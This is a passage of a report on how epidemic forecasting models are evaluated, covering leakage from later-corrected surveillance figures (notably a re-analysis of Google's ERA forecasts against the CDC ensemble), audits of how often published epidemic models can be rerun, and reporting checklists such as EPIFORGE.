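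There is also evidence against overlap as the main explanation. The paper describes TimesFM's training data as a mix of real and synthetic series, and Chronos-2's as large synthetic datasets, which are computer-generated and can't contain the Czech case counts. Yet the two models did about equally well, with no statistically significant difference between them. If TimesFM had won because it had memorized pandemic data, it should have clearly beaten Chronos-2.

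Developers could remove much of the doubt by publishing which series they trained on and the date of the latest value. Testers could then compare a model's lead over the last-value baseline before and after that date. If the lead shrank sharply, overlap between the training and test data would be a likely reason. A change in the epidemic could have the same effect, so testers should check whether models trained only on the test series also did worse against the baseline after that date.

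## What happens when a model is tested on figures that were corrected later?

A chronological split keeps later weeks out of a model's training data, but it doesn't keep out later corrections to earlier weeks. Health agencies keep correcting a week's figure for months. If a team downloads the data in May and tests a model on December, the model gets figures that nobody had in December. This is a form of information leakage, and even a careful team can miss it because every date in the test looks right.

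### How one figure changes

Some hospitals file late, as many did for the influenza reports of 2 December 2026. Holidays lengthen the delay because the staff who file reports are away. Hospitals also reclassify patients, for example when a patient counted as a COVID-19 case turns out to have influenza.

In this invented example, a state publishes its COVID-19 admissions for the week ending 21 December, then corrects the figure three times.

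| Date of publication | Admissions, week ending 21 December | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 24 December | 120 | First figure; many hospitals have not filed |
| 2 January | 182 | Most late reports arrive |
| 8 January | 210 | The last hospitals file |
| 5 February | 204 | One hospital reclassifies six patients as influenza cases |

A forecaster on 24 December sees admissions drop from 170 to 120 and may conclude that the wave has peaked. In the corrected data, downloaded in May, admissions for the same two weeks rise from 176 to 204. The following week's total is eventually 220. The table below gives the errors of two simple methods in forecasting that total.

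| | Figures as of 24 December | Final figures |
|---|---|---|
| Week ending 7 December | 160 | 160 |
| Week ending 14 December | 170 | 176 |
| Week ending 21 December | 120 | 204 |
| Last-value baseline: forecast (error) | 120 (100) | 204 (16) |
| Average of the last three weeks: forecast (error) | 150 (70) | 180 (40) |

Using the final figures cuts the baseline's error from 100 to 16, although the method is the same. It also reverses the ranking. The average was the better method on 24 December because it relied less on an incomplete figure, but the baseline looks much better in May. Giving every model the same final figures treats them equally, but it can still lead a health department to choose the wrong one.

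A comparison between two forecasts is unfair when only one of them uses the final figures. Suppose that on 24 December a team knows holiday reports run late, so it raises its forecast to 185. Its error of 35 is very good given the data available that day. In a retrospective test, the last-value baseline would beat it with an error of 16, because the baseline would repeat a corrected figure that wasn't available until February.

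Final figures are the right outcome to score forecasts against, as long as the tester uses the same version for every forecast. But later information leaks into the test when corrected figures are used to build or run the model. They can be the latest values in its input, or part of its training data, where they make it rely too heavily on the latest value. Developers can also use them to choose between versions of the model.

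Economists have the same problem, because statistical offices revise employment and output figures. *Forecasting through the Rear-View Mirror* (2014) reports that a sizable share of the apparent power of macroeconomic data to predict returns on US Treasury bonds comes from data revisions, which investors could not have traded on.

### An AI system against the CDC ensemble

The best-documented case in epidemic forecasting involves Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a Google system that Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) describe in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. *Nature* published the paper on 19 May 2026, the same day that Dorfman and Brenner (2026) presented the tool to a wider audience in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*.

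Like TusoAI, ERA has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program to improve its score. A tree search chooses which existing program to rewrite next, favouring those with good scores but sometimes picking ones it has rarely built on.

One of the paper's tasks was to forecast weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024–25 season. The programs had to forecast the current week and the next three, in the format of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the CDC coordinates.

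Aygün and colleagues designed a rolling test with 14 separate searches:

1. A search produced 2,000 programs, which could use admissions since August 2020 and the population of each state.
2. The system scored the programs by their mean WIS on forecasts from six consecutive weekly dates, the validation dates.
3. The best program then made the forecasts for the next three weekly dates.
4. The whole window moved forward by two weeks, and a new search began.

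The resulting forecasts, which the team calls Google Retrospective, had a mean WIS of 25.9, 11% lower than the hub ensemble's 29.1. This is a large gain, since individual teams rarely beat the ensemble.

The teams behind the ensemble made their forecasts each week from the figures published by then. Aygün and colleagues say in their methods section that they used the data available on 1 May 2025 for the whole season, "ignoring potential differences in data available at the date of forecast." Their test dates run to 31 May, so the figures for the last weeks must come from a later download. They didn't measure how much the difference in data mattered. In a caption in the supplement, they attribute the gain to better prediction and rule out "statistical artifacts."

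### The re-analysis

Bracher and Funk (2026) disagreed in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, citing two clues in the published results. The first was the forecasts dated 28 December 2024, which real teams made around Christmas. Google Retrospective's mean WIS on that date was 49, compared with 73 for the ensemble, and that date accounted for 28% of the total gain. The second was in the plots for Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico, where the ensemble's forecasts repeatedly started at a level that didn't match the final figures for the weeks just before, as would happen if teams had seen different figures at the time.

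Neither clue was proof, so they asked the Google team for the underlying material, and the team shared it. For each state and forecast date, they could then compare both forecasts with the latest figure as it stood that day and with the same figure after correction.

They first looked at the nine cases, out of 1,430, in which the latest figure later changed by the most admissions. The ensemble's mean WIS in those cases was 189 and Google Retrospective's was 88. The nine cases account for about 20% of the whole gain, which the averages confirm:

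$$\frac{9\times(189-88)}{1{,}430\times(29.1-25.9)}=\frac{909}{4{,}576}\approx 0.20$$

Without the nine extreme cases, the gain would fall only from 11% to about 9%, so the result for all 1,430 cases is more important. Bracher and Funk sorted these cases into five groups by how much the latest figure later changed, once by percentage and once by number of admissions. The table gives Google Retrospective's relative WIS, with the ensemble as the reference.

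| Change in percent | Share of cases | Relative WIS | Change in admissions | Share of cases | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 | Up to 1 | 27% | 1.01 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 | 2–5 | 21% | 0.95 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 | 6–10 | 13% | 0.99 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 | 11–25 | 20% | 0.91 |
| 25–380% | 18% | 0.69 | 26–603 | 19% | 0.81 |

The new system and the ensemble were equally good where the latest figure barely changed, but the new system's score was 31% lower where the figure later changed by more than a quarter.

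The table also allows a rough estimate of how much of the gain came from the bottom row. The overall ratio is a weighted average of the ratio in that row and the ratio in the four rows above it, where the weight $w$ is the bottom row's share of the ensemble's total WIS. Bracher and Funk give 0.93 for the upper four percentage groups together, so

$$0.89=0.93\,(1-w)+0.69\,w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w\approx\tfrac{1}{6}$$

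A 31% improvement on a sixth of the total accounts for about 5 of the 11 percentage points. When the groups are formed by number of admissions, the upper four together have a ratio of 0.95, so $w$ is about 0.43 and the bottom row accounts for about 8 of the 11 points. Rounding in the published ratios could shift either estimate by a point or more. By these estimates, fewer than a fifth of the cases account for about half to three quarters of the gain.

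### Could something else explain the pattern?

Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually the entire gain. The one serious alternative is that the model really is better. The weeks with the largest corrections are often holiday weeks near a winter peak, which are hard to forecast and so leave a better model more room to improve. The gain would then be concentrated in those weeks even without leakage.

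Google Retrospective's programs were never given provisional figures, so they could not have learned to correct them. In the nine extreme cases, the ensemble started from a wrong level, while the programs started from the corrected one, which they could not have worked out from anything published at the time.

Second, the pattern appears under both ways of sorting. Large changes in the number of admissions mostly occur in big states, while large percentage changes occur easily in small ones, where a correction from 4 to 6 is 50%. If the gain came only from big states or only from small ones, it should have appeared under one way of sorting and weakened under the other.

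The third comes from the original paper, where Aygün and colleagues report a mean WIS of 12.85 for the ensemble and 14.39 for Google Retrospective on three dates in April 2025. Three dates are too few to rank the models, but a system that was generally 11% better would not be expected to score 12% worse when it also had the corrected data.

The middle rows are harder to interpret. In the 61% of cases where the latest figure changed by 10% or less, Google Retrospective's score was still 6% lower than the ensemble's. The gain is also larger in the 1–5% group than in the 5–10% group, so it doesn't rise steadily with the size of the correction. Small corrections may matter more than they seem to, and earlier weeks may have changed too, since the cases are sorted only by the change in the latest figure. Some of the 6% could also be real skill. The re-analysis is strong evidence that most of the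 11% came from leakage, but weaker evidence that all of it did.

There may have been a second leak, which Bracher and Funk don't discuss. In the first search, the last validation date was 9 November and the first test date was 16 November. Forecasts dated 9 November extend to the week ending 30 November. Scoring them required admissions data for three weeks that hadn't ended when a real team would have made its forecast dated 16 November. Across all the validation dates, 6 of the 24 combinations of date and horizon depended on data from weeks that hadn't ended by then.

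Unless the team left those combinations out, the search chose its programs partly by how well they did in the test period. The effect is probably smaller than that of the corrections, because it influences only which program is chosen. But it would have helped the new system in every row of the table, including the first, so the tie in that row may make the new system look slightly better than it is.

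Rerunning the test on the figures as they stood on each date would settle the matter. Bracher and Funk re-analysed existing forecasts instead. The searches would also have to run again on the old figures, because they picked the winning programs for their results on corrected data. Aygün and colleagues report that each forecasting program took 1.2 minutes on average, so 14 searches of 2,000 programs each would need about 560 hours of computing, which is feasible when many machines share the work.

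The paper's other forecasting result has the same weakness. Aygün and colleagues report that 14 of ERA's strategies beat the ensemble, the best with a mean WIS of 11.63. These comparisons all use the same three April dates and corrected data, and the re-analysis doesn't cover them. Some of the 14 may also have come out ahead by luck, because the team tried dozens of strategies, nine of which did worse than the hub's baseline.

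Bracher and Funk promise to link any reply from the Google team, and their note has no such link so far. They stress that matching the ensemble is still impressive and that the case gives little reason to doubt the method. Martinson and colleagues report that a revised version of the system matched or beat CDC's ensembles in real time in 2025–26. That result can't confirm the figure for 2024–25, because the team had changed the method and a model's ranking can shift a good deal from one season to the next.

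### Why outsiders could find the leak

Aygün and colleagues had disclosed in their methods section that the comparison was uneven, but readers couldn't tell from this whether the unevenness accounted for half a percentage point of the difference or all eleven. Bracher and Funk write that studies using the hubs' archives often mention their use of final data only as a limitation, though they don't count how many do. They think many authors underestimate the bias.

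None of the referee reports in the *Peer Review File* (2026) that accompanies the *Nature* article mentions data revisions. One referee examined the COVID-19 forecasts closely and asked for plots of the places and periods with the greatest improvement, worried that a program could score well in quiet weeks by always predicting a low number. That was a sensible concern about a different problem, but plots of this kind in the final supplement gave Bracher and Funk their second clue.

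Several referees objected that the search code was missing. When the team supplied some, one referee called it too generic to reproduce any of the experiments. The re-analysis needed the individual forecasts rather than that code, because an average WIS of 25.9 can't be split between weeks with large and small corrections.

The re-analysis depended as much on the hub as on the Google team. The hub's archive holds the ensemble's forecasts as submitted, so nobody had to reconstruct them. The two forecasts and the two versions of the data for each case would fit in one small file, which is much easier to release than a system that depends on a commercial language model. The Google team's data and the code for the re-analysis are now in a public repository, so readers can check the table above or sort the cases differently.

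### Saving the figures as they stood

Most databases overwrite an old figure when a new one arrives. An archive of data snapshots adds a dated row instead. If $x_w^{(v)}$ is the figure for week $w$ as published on date $v$, the snapshot for forecast date $t$ is

$$D_t=\{x_w^{(v_w)}\}, \qquad v_w=\text{the latest publication date for week } w \text{ that is not after } t$$

Srivastava and colleagues require this dataset in EpiBench. In the invented example, the archive would hold four rows for the week ending 21 December. A request for the data as of 24 December would return 120, and one as of 1 March would return 204.

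The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University runs a public archive called Epidata. Users can request a data series as it stood on a past date, so a rolling test can load a different snapshot at each step. Bracher and Funk point to the group's collection of COVID-19 indicators as an existing way to retrieve earlier versions of the data, which weakens the excuse that only final figures are available.

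A tester can still make mistakes with an archive. Every input needs a snapshot, including hospital data, wastewater readings and any other data that agencies revise. The time of day can matter too. If teams had to submit by noon and the agency published a correction at three, a snapshot labelled with that date may include a figure that the teams didn't have when they submitted.

The outcome data also need a fixed version. In the example, a paper scoring forecasts in mid-January would use 210 for the week ending 21 December, and one scoring them in March would use 204, so identical forecasts would get different scores. EpiBenchmark, which Joseph Lemaitre and colleagues at the Atlantic Coast Center for Infectious Disease Dynamics and Analytics released in 2026, is meant to prevent this. Bracher and Funk cite it as an example of new tools that fetch a dated version of the outcomes and freeze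 it, so that everyone scores against the same numbers. They cite version 0.0.1, so it is too early to say whether modellers will adopt it.

### When nobody saved the old figures

Many older outbreaks, and surveillance systems in many countries, have no archive of the figures as they were first published. Old weekly bulletins are the first place to look for them, because a printed or PDF report keeps its original figures. Typing in the latest figure from each bulletin is tedious, but that figure is the most important one to recover.

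If no bulletins exist, a team can withhold the most recent week and forecast from the one before, whose figure is likely to be more complete. In the invented example, the last-value baseline would then start from 176 and miss the outcome of 220 by 44, compared with an error of 16 using final figures and 100 using the figures available at the time. This is a compromise because it hides information that real forecasters had, and some corrections arrive more than a week late.

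Another option is to estimate what the first reports would have been. Suppose the agency has saved both the first and final figures for one recent winter, and the first reports came to 60%, 80% and 95% of the final figure in different weeks. To test a model on an older week with a final figure of 300, the team can run it three times, with 180, 240 and 285 as the latest value, and average the scores. This assumes hospitals reported about as slowly in the older years as in the recent one. A new reporting rule can make this assumption false, and a holiday week needs percentages from other holiday weeks.

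This kind of simulation is also an easy way to check a claimed improvement. If a model's lead over the last-value baseline disappears when both get a latest figure that is 20% too low, the lead depended on better data than forecasters usually have.

None of these substitutes makes it fair to compare a retrospective model with forecasts that teams submitted in real time. Without snapshots, it is safer for a team to rerun rival models on the same altered data and compare its model with those, and the paper should say that the result is not a ranking against the hub. Teams can easily avoid the problem in future seasons by scheduling a weekly download that saves a dated copy of the agency's file. After one winter, they will have their own archive.

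## How often can others rerun a published epidemic model?

Outsiders can seldom rerun a published epidemic model from what its authors released. The Google team sent its forecasts to Bracher and Funk on request, but trying a model on other data requires the model itself. In *Reproducibility of COVID-era infectious disease models*, Henderson, Hickson and colleagues (2024) downloaded and ran the code of published papers to find out how often papers supply a working model.

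### Rerunning 193 papers

The team searched Google Scholar for infectious disease models released between January 2020 and August 2022 and found 7,826 different results. They drew 100 eligible papers at random and added the 100 most cited, for a total of 193 because seven were in both sets. Each paper had to contain its own computed results on how a disease spreads.

For each paper, the researchers set up two virtual machines (simulated computers with nothing left over from earlier work), one running Windows and one running Linux. They followed the authors' instructions, fixed very minor faults and set no time limit, so some runs took weeks. They called a paper fully reproducible if its code produced all the graphs, tables and numbers in the main article, and partly reproducible if it produced at least one.

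| | 100 random papers | 100 most cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| Link to data | 67 | 80 |
| Link to code | 19 | 48 |
| Fully reproducible | 4 | 11 |
| Partly reproducible | 8 | 22 |

The most cited papers were fully reproducible more often, mainly because more of them came with code. Among papers with code, the rates were similar, at 11 of 48 for the most cited papers and 4 of 19 for the other set. With a sample of 100, four fully reproducible papers are consistent with a true share of about 1% to 10%.

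For most papers, Henderson and colleagues had nothing to run, and they very rarely saw code that ran properly but gave different results from the paper. These figures therefore don't mean that 96 of the random papers were wrong.

The auditors also accepted differences they attributed to randomness in the code or to updated data. This is reasonable for an audit of modelling in general, but when one neural network outperforms another by 2%, a 2% difference between runs could change their ranking.

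### Why reruns fail

Of the random papers, 81 had no working link to code. Where there was code, Henderson and colleagues met these obstacles:

- Many repositories were incomplete. Some produced only part of the published results or no figures at all, and others depended on private scripts that the authors had not released.
- Some authors released only an example of their method, which could not produce the paper's results.
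- Some papers had several scripts and no clear instructions on the order in which to run them. The team tried different orders, with mixed success.
- One paper needed proprietary data that the team could not obtain.

Wrong file paths and missing packages were also common, but the team could often fix them easily and did not count them as failures. Authors seldom notice such faults because their own computers have the missing script and the right folder.

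Instructions made no clear difference to reproducibility. Three of the 14 randomly selected papers with instructions were fully reproducible, compared with one of the five without. With so few papers, the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit.

Thirty-four of the papers appeared in journals that required a statement on code availability, but only 18 of these papers had a working link. The rule, as Henderson and colleagues define it, requires only a statement, not the code itself, so authors may be able to comply by writing that their code is unavailable.

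Reruns fail for similar reasons in other fields. *Reproducible analytical pipelines for healthcare discrete‑event simulation*, a guide from November 2026, describes a check of 24 political science papers, of which only four could be rerun easily and without error. In computational physics, researchers spent up to 40 hours on each of seven articles and only partly succeeded with each. Reruns worked more often at *Management Science*, a journal that has required authors to provide data and code since 2019. Code also stops working as software changes. *Improving reproducibility of data analysis and code in medical research* cites a review of more than 9,000 R scripts, most of which failed on a clean system.

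AI agents can also make an analysis hard to rerun, because an agent may write new code each time. *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents* (Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani, 2026) describes a system in which the agent writes a short configuration file instead. Software checks the file, tested library code runs the simulation, and the system saves the configuration in the output folder. The system covers mechanistic models, so it doesn't solve this problem for neural networks.

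### Counting what authors share

Other audits only check whether authors shared their data and code. The largest, *A meta-epidemiological assessment of transparency indicators of infectious disease models* (Zavalis and Ioannidis, 2022), used software to search 1,338 open-access papers from 2019 and 2021 for phrases suggesting that their authors had shared code or data.

| Papers | Number | Shared code | Shared data |
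|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,338 | 21.5% | 24.8% |
| 2019 | 216 | 17.6% | 27.3% |
| 2021 | 1,122 | 22.3% | 24.3% |
| 2021, COVID-19 only | 818 | 25.3% | 24.3% |
| 2021, other diseases | 304 | 14.1% | 24.3% |
| Compartmental models | 511 | 20.4% | 20.2% |
| Time-series models | 337 | 19.3% | 24.0% |
| Models of spread in space and time | 279 | 18.6% | 30.1% |
| Agent-based models, which simulate individual people | 186 | 33.9% | 31.2% |

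The small rise in code sharing between 2019 and 2021 could be due to chance, but COVID-19 papers shared code more often than other papers from the same year. Time-series models are the closest in the table to this report's forecasting models, and fewer than a fifth of the time-series papers shared code.

The search software makes mistakes, so Zavalis and Ioannidis checked a tenth of the papers by hand. Of 29 papers that the software had marked as sharing code, 24 really did. Of 106 that it had not marked, 11 did as well. The corrected share is therefore

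$$0.215\times\frac{24}{29}+0.785\times\frac{11}{106}\approx 0.26$$

The same correction raises the estimate for data sharing from 24.8% to 41.1%, because the software often missed links to data. The figures for each year and type of model are uncorrected, so the table is better for comparing groups than for judging how many papers share data.

The same problem existed before COVID-19. *A systematic review and evaluation of Zika virus forecasting and prediction research* (Kobres, Chretien and colleagues, 2019) covers 73 studies published by March 2017, during or soon after the Zika epidemic in the Americas. Readers could get all the relevant data for 40% of the studies and all the code for 29%. For 62%, they could get no code.

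Kobres and colleagues also judged that 54% of the studies described their methods in enough detail for others to reproduce them. They based this on reading the papers, which can overestimate how many are reproducible. Henderson and colleagues reran a sample of papers and could not reproduce all the results for 11 of the 14 randomly chosen papers that had both code and instructions.

### A checklist with 22 questions

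In *Inter-rater reliability of the infectious disease modeling reproducibility checklist (IDMRC)*, Pokutnaya, Van Panhuis and colleagues (2023) tested a checklist of what a paper must include before others can reproduce it. The IDMRC is more specific about software and computers than the EPIFORGE checklist. Four reviewers independently applied the IDMRC's 22 questions to 46 COVID-19 modelling papers from March to July 2020, 39 of them preprints.

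They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Reviewers who agree 80% of the time have a kappa of 0.5 if chance alone would give 60% agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. The table lists one item from each of the checklist's six groups.

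| Group | Example of an item | Papers that included it | Average kappa for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational environment | Version of the operating system | 2% | 0.90 |
| Analytical software | Name of the software | 62% | 0.74 |
| Model description | Description in the paper itself | 92% | 0.71 |
| Model implementation | The code | 25% | 0.68 |
| Data | The input data | 70% | 0.37 |
| Experimental protocol | Clear account of how the parts produce the results | 19% | 0.63 |

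Pokutnaya and colleagues report that over 70% of papers provided data and under 30% provided the model implementation. The data figure is less certain because reviewers agreed least on the questions about data. They may have differed over whether a model's parameters count as input data, which the revised checklist says they do. Even so, this disagreement does not easily explain a gap of 45 percentage points.

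Peer review added little of the missing information. Four of the ten highest- and lowest-rated papers later moved from preprint servers to journals, and only one of them met another checklist item, by adding an identifier for its software.

### Do these figures apply to machine learning?

Nobody appears to have published an audit in 2025 or 2026 that reruns machine-learning papers on epidemic forecasting. The audits above cover modelling in general, including papers that estimate how contagious a disease is or compare lockdown policies. Only eight of the 73 Zika studies predicted the epidemic curve.

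The reruns by Henderson and colleagues are especially weak evidence about neural networks, which researchers usually write in Python. Only one of the 19 randomly chosen papers with code and six of the 48 most cited ones used Python. Their 4% figure is a reason to expect trouble with machine-learning papers, but not an estimate of how many would work.

*Machine Learning Techniques Applied to COVID-19 Prediction* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is the closest audit. It reviewed 136 journal articles from 2020 to 2023 without rerunning any of their models. It found open code for 23 articles (17%) and public data for 69 (51%), and only 67 described their data preparation. Data sharing was about three times as common as code sharing, a ratio similar to that in Henderson and colleagues' random sample of papers. The gap was much smaller in the Zika review and in the papers that Zavalis and Ioannidis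 searched.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that machine-learning models usually forecast better than other models, because they won in 31 of the 36 papers that compared the two kinds. In one of those 31 papers, the winner was a "naive method", which the review's table lists under machine learning. The term normally means a forecast that repeats the last observed value. It beat ARIMA and five other simple methods. In the other 30 papers, the same researchers usually set up both the winning and the losing models, and without their code nobody can check how carefully they set up the losing ones.

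A reader who wants to compare two published models by running them needs the code for both. If 17% of papers release code and the reader picks two at random, both will have released it in about 3% of cases ($0.17^2\approx 0.03$), and the code for both will work in even fewer.

Newer papers may be easier to rerun. *Ten quick tips to build a Model Life Cycle*, a 2025 article, argues that sharing should be easier for machine learning because authors mostly combine functions from standard packages. But under the NeurIPS conference checklist that Lyu and colleagues filled in for their benchmark, reviewers can't reject a paper just because it lacks code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it is for a new benchmark. So although recent benchmarks are open, papers that introduce a single new model may not be.

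Sharing may be more common among modelling teams in closer contact with governments. In *Modelling practices, data provisioning, sharing and dissemination needs for pandemic decision-making*, a 2025 survey, European modellers reported that they had made code public for 31 of their 66 pandemic studies (47%). However, the studies came from only 11 institutions, and the modellers reported on their own work.

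*Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories*, published in February 2026, describes an ongoing review of whether the code for clinical prediction models is available and reproducible. The review will soon provide better evidence for that field, but the results will apply only loosely to epidemics because clinical prediction models predict what will happen to individual patients.

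### Why data without code leaves a comparison undecided

Suppose that team A publishes its weekly admissions data and reports a mean absolute error of 23 for model A. Team B downloads the file and tests model B. It doesn't know how many weeks A kept for testing, or whether A scored the weeks in which it had filled a gap with the last reported value. Team B could reasonably choose any of these four tests:

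| Test | Error of the last-value baseline | Error of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Last 52 weeks, filled weeks scored | 26 | 22 |
| Last 52 weeks, filled weeks left out | 30 | 24 |
| Last 104 weeks, filled weeks scored | 22 | 19 |
| Last 104 weeks, filled weeks left out | 25 | 20 |

Model B beats 23 in three tests and loses in the other, and the shared data don't show which test team A ran.

If A's paper also gives the baseline's error as 30, only the second test fits, and model A is better on that test. A published baseline error can therefore make up for some of the missing code, although one matching number could be a coincidence. Team B still can't find out how model A would do on this winter's data, or whether A's code used information that wasn't available at the time of the forecast.

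Team B could ask for the code, but the Google team's response to Bracher and Funk may not be typical. Zavalis and Ioannidis cite an attempt to get code from health-economics modelers, of whom 7.3% replied and 1.6% agreed to share it.

An AI agent could also rewrite the code from the paper's description. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) describes a test of whether agents could reproduce social-science papers without their code. The strongest models matched more than 40% of the coefficients and standard errors exactly after rounding, but whole papers remained hard to reproduce. Newer models would probably do better. Neural networks are harder to check than most regressions, though, because their scores change with the random seed, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the agent's code is wrong.

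### Does a successful rerun prove anything?

Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that a successful rerun doesn't show that a model is right, and that working code may still contain bugs. A rerun also repeats any flaws in the test. Anyone who had rerun the Google Retrospective project on the same corrected data would probably have repeated its leak and found a similar gain.

A rerun also repeats only the tests that the original study did. *Predictive modelling approaches for childhood diarrhoeal disease*, a review from November 2026, covers 19 studies that forecast diarrhoea in whole populations. Only three explicitly reported testing their model on a later period than the one used to fit it. Rerunning the others might only confirm how well each model fits the data it was built on.

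Someone who has working code can change one thing at a time and run it again, so this objection applies only to a rerun that changes nothing. They can replace the final figures with an older snapshot of the data, try ten random seeds, or check in the code what a label such as "Naive" means. They could do none of this with only a published average.

### Running a rival's model on new data

Working code helps teams compare models mainly by letting them run a rival's model on their own data, alongside their own model in the same test. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026), for example, compares a mechanistic model with neural networks that have epidemic equations built into their training. The code for both is public, along with the processed data and both sets of results in one format, so another team could add its own model without rebuilding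 either.

Henderson and colleagues did not measure how often published code runs on new data. A script written for a fixed list of US states might reproduce every figure in its paper but fail on data from Brazil. The example code that they could not count as reproducible might be easier to run on new data, because its authors wrote it to demonstrate the method. We know only that at most 19 of the 100 random papers offered any code that another team could use.

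Readers can check the figures in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, which describes the InfluPaint model, without running the model. According to the paper, a single command redraws them from saved outputs. The trained network and the code for training and running it are also public, so other researchers can make new forecasts.

Some teams release their code but not their data. *Toward accurate prediction of pediatric epidemic disease patient volume*, from March 2026, describes a neural network that forecasts childhood influenza at one hospital in the Chaoshan region of China. Its code is public, but the authors withhold the patient data for privacy reasons. Another hospital can run the network on its own records and compare the network with its own model. But without the original data, it can't first check that its set-up reproduces the published score.

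## What should a forecasting paper release, and what if its data are confidential?

Many of the reruns failed because the authors had left something out. The EPIFORGE 2020 checklist, which Pollett and colleagues published in October 2021, is the main attempt to agree on what an epidemic forecasting paper should contain.

### The EPIFORGE checklist

A steering committee of six drafted 20 items and invited 69 experts to vote on them; 46 took part. The panel included modellers, epidemiologists, journal editors and health officials who use forecasts, according to *The EPIFORGE 2020 statement*, an earlier text on the website of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In three rounds of email in late 2019, the panellists graded each item from 1 to 10. The committee kept items that averaged at least 8 and dropped those below 5. In January 2020, 20 panellists met in Baltimore or joined by video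 and decided the remaining items by simple majority.

The final checklist has 19 items. These bear most directly on comparing models:

| Item | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| 5 | Where the input data come from, with references |
| 6 | The source data, or the reason for withholding them |
| 7 | How they filled gaps, treated outliers and rescaled the data |
| 9 | The model code, or the reason for withholding it |
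| 10 | How they validated the model, over what period, and how many models they considered |
| 11 | Which accuracy score they used, and why |
| 12 | A comparison with a benchmark or another model, and why they chose it |
| 13 | The forecast horizon, and why it has that length |
| 16 | A time-stamped version number, if they publish the forecasts as data |

Item 12 is the most demanding. If a published model clearly beats simpler ones on the same kind of target, authors should compare their own model with it as far as possible, which usually means getting someone else's code to work.

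Items 6 and 9 are much easier to satisfy, because authors can give a reason for withholding the data or code instead of releasing them. Pollett and colleagues accept intellectual property as a reason for withholding code, and also the worry that others will use a model without understanding its limits. The earlier text called code sharing "optional, but encouraged", and the published version calls it "strongly encouraged". A paper can therefore meet every item without releasing any data or code, and a stated reason doesn't help someone who wants to run the model. But journals and funders can learn from these reasons which barriers to remove, and a stricter rule might have put many authors off using the checklist.

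The checklist also covers only reporting, so a team that tests its model on corrected figures complies if it says so, as the Google team did.

### Does it fit machine learning?

Pollett and colleagues wrote their 19 items for every kind of epidemic model, and the items omit some details that matter for neural networks. None covers random seeds, software versions, trained networks or pretraining data. Item 6 covers source data, but not the version that existed on each forecast date.

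The checklist of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, which Lyu and colleagues completed for their benchmark, fills some of these gaps. Authors have to state how they split the data and chose the settings, which sources of random variation their error bars cover, and how much computing they used. They should also disclose whether failed or preliminary experiments took more computing than the published ones, which roughly indicates how much the team tuned its own model. But no question covers forecast dates or data revisions, so a paper could pass even if every forecast used figures that weren't available on the forecast date.

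Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, proposed "model info sheets" to address that problem. They found reports of information leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers, and sorted it into eight types. The sheets require authors to check for each type. They also re-examined predictions of civil war, where complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, and found that the complex models were not meaningfully better once the errors were corrected. A machine-learning paper on epidemics would need parts of all three lists.

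### Do authors use it?

Some papers include a completed EPIFORGE table, as *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) does, listing the page where readers can find each item. The table is a good index, but it doesn't show whether the page listed for item 6 links to the data or explains why they weren't shared.

*A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates* (Lim, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) used nine criteria adapted from the checklist to grade 176 studies that mapped the risk of dengue, Zika and similar diseases. The median score was 13 out of 18, and 117 studies rated "high" or "very high". Only 86 of the 176 had tested their predictions on data held out from the fitting, so at least 31 got a good grade for reporting without such a test. The scores also can't show that the checklist improved anything,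 because the search covered papers going back to 2002 and ended in June 2022, eight months after EPIFORGE came out.

Nobody appears to have measured how many forecasting papers follow EPIFORGE today, and there is little evidence that authors widely ignore it. In one small, discouraging review, *Computational forecasting using Swedish data in the vaccination phase*, Saxne Jöud, Thorén and colleagues (2026) found six papers that met their criteria but couldn't pool the results because the papers reported performance so differently. Three papers had no code, and the reviewers judged those models too complex to rebuild from the descriptions. Two of the three used neural networks, and the reviewers couldn't establish how either model had been fitted.

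### A complete release

The following parts would let an outsider repeat a comparison and then change it.

| Part of the release | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Input data as they stood on each forecast date | Give a rival model exactly the same information |
| Outcome data used for scoring, with the download date | Score new forecasts against the same numbers |
| Code that prepares the data | Prepare a rival's data the same way, or see whether the ranking survives a different choice |
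| Test dates, places and horizons | Match the results with other models' forecasts for the same weeks |
| Settings, including those tried and rejected, and random seeds | Check whether the rivals got equal tuning, and whether a lead is larger than the effect of chance |
| Software environment, with version numbers | Run the code, and rule out a changed library as the cause of a different score |
| Trained model, with the last date in its training data | Make new forecasts without repeating the training |
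| Individual forecasts, including the baseline's | Calculate any score for any group of weeks without running anything |

*Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* comes close to a complete release. Its authors followed EPIFORGE, published all their data and code, and listed the versions of Python, R and their main modelling library.

Releasing only the final trained model is of limited use. A network trained on data up to 2026 can forecast next winter, but nobody can test it fairly on 2024, because its training data include that year. To repeat a rolling test without retraining, others need the network as it was at each step. Lyu and colleagues fit a separate network for each horizon. A team that did this for four horizons and retrained 47 times, as in the earlier example of a rolling test, would have to store 188 networks for each method.

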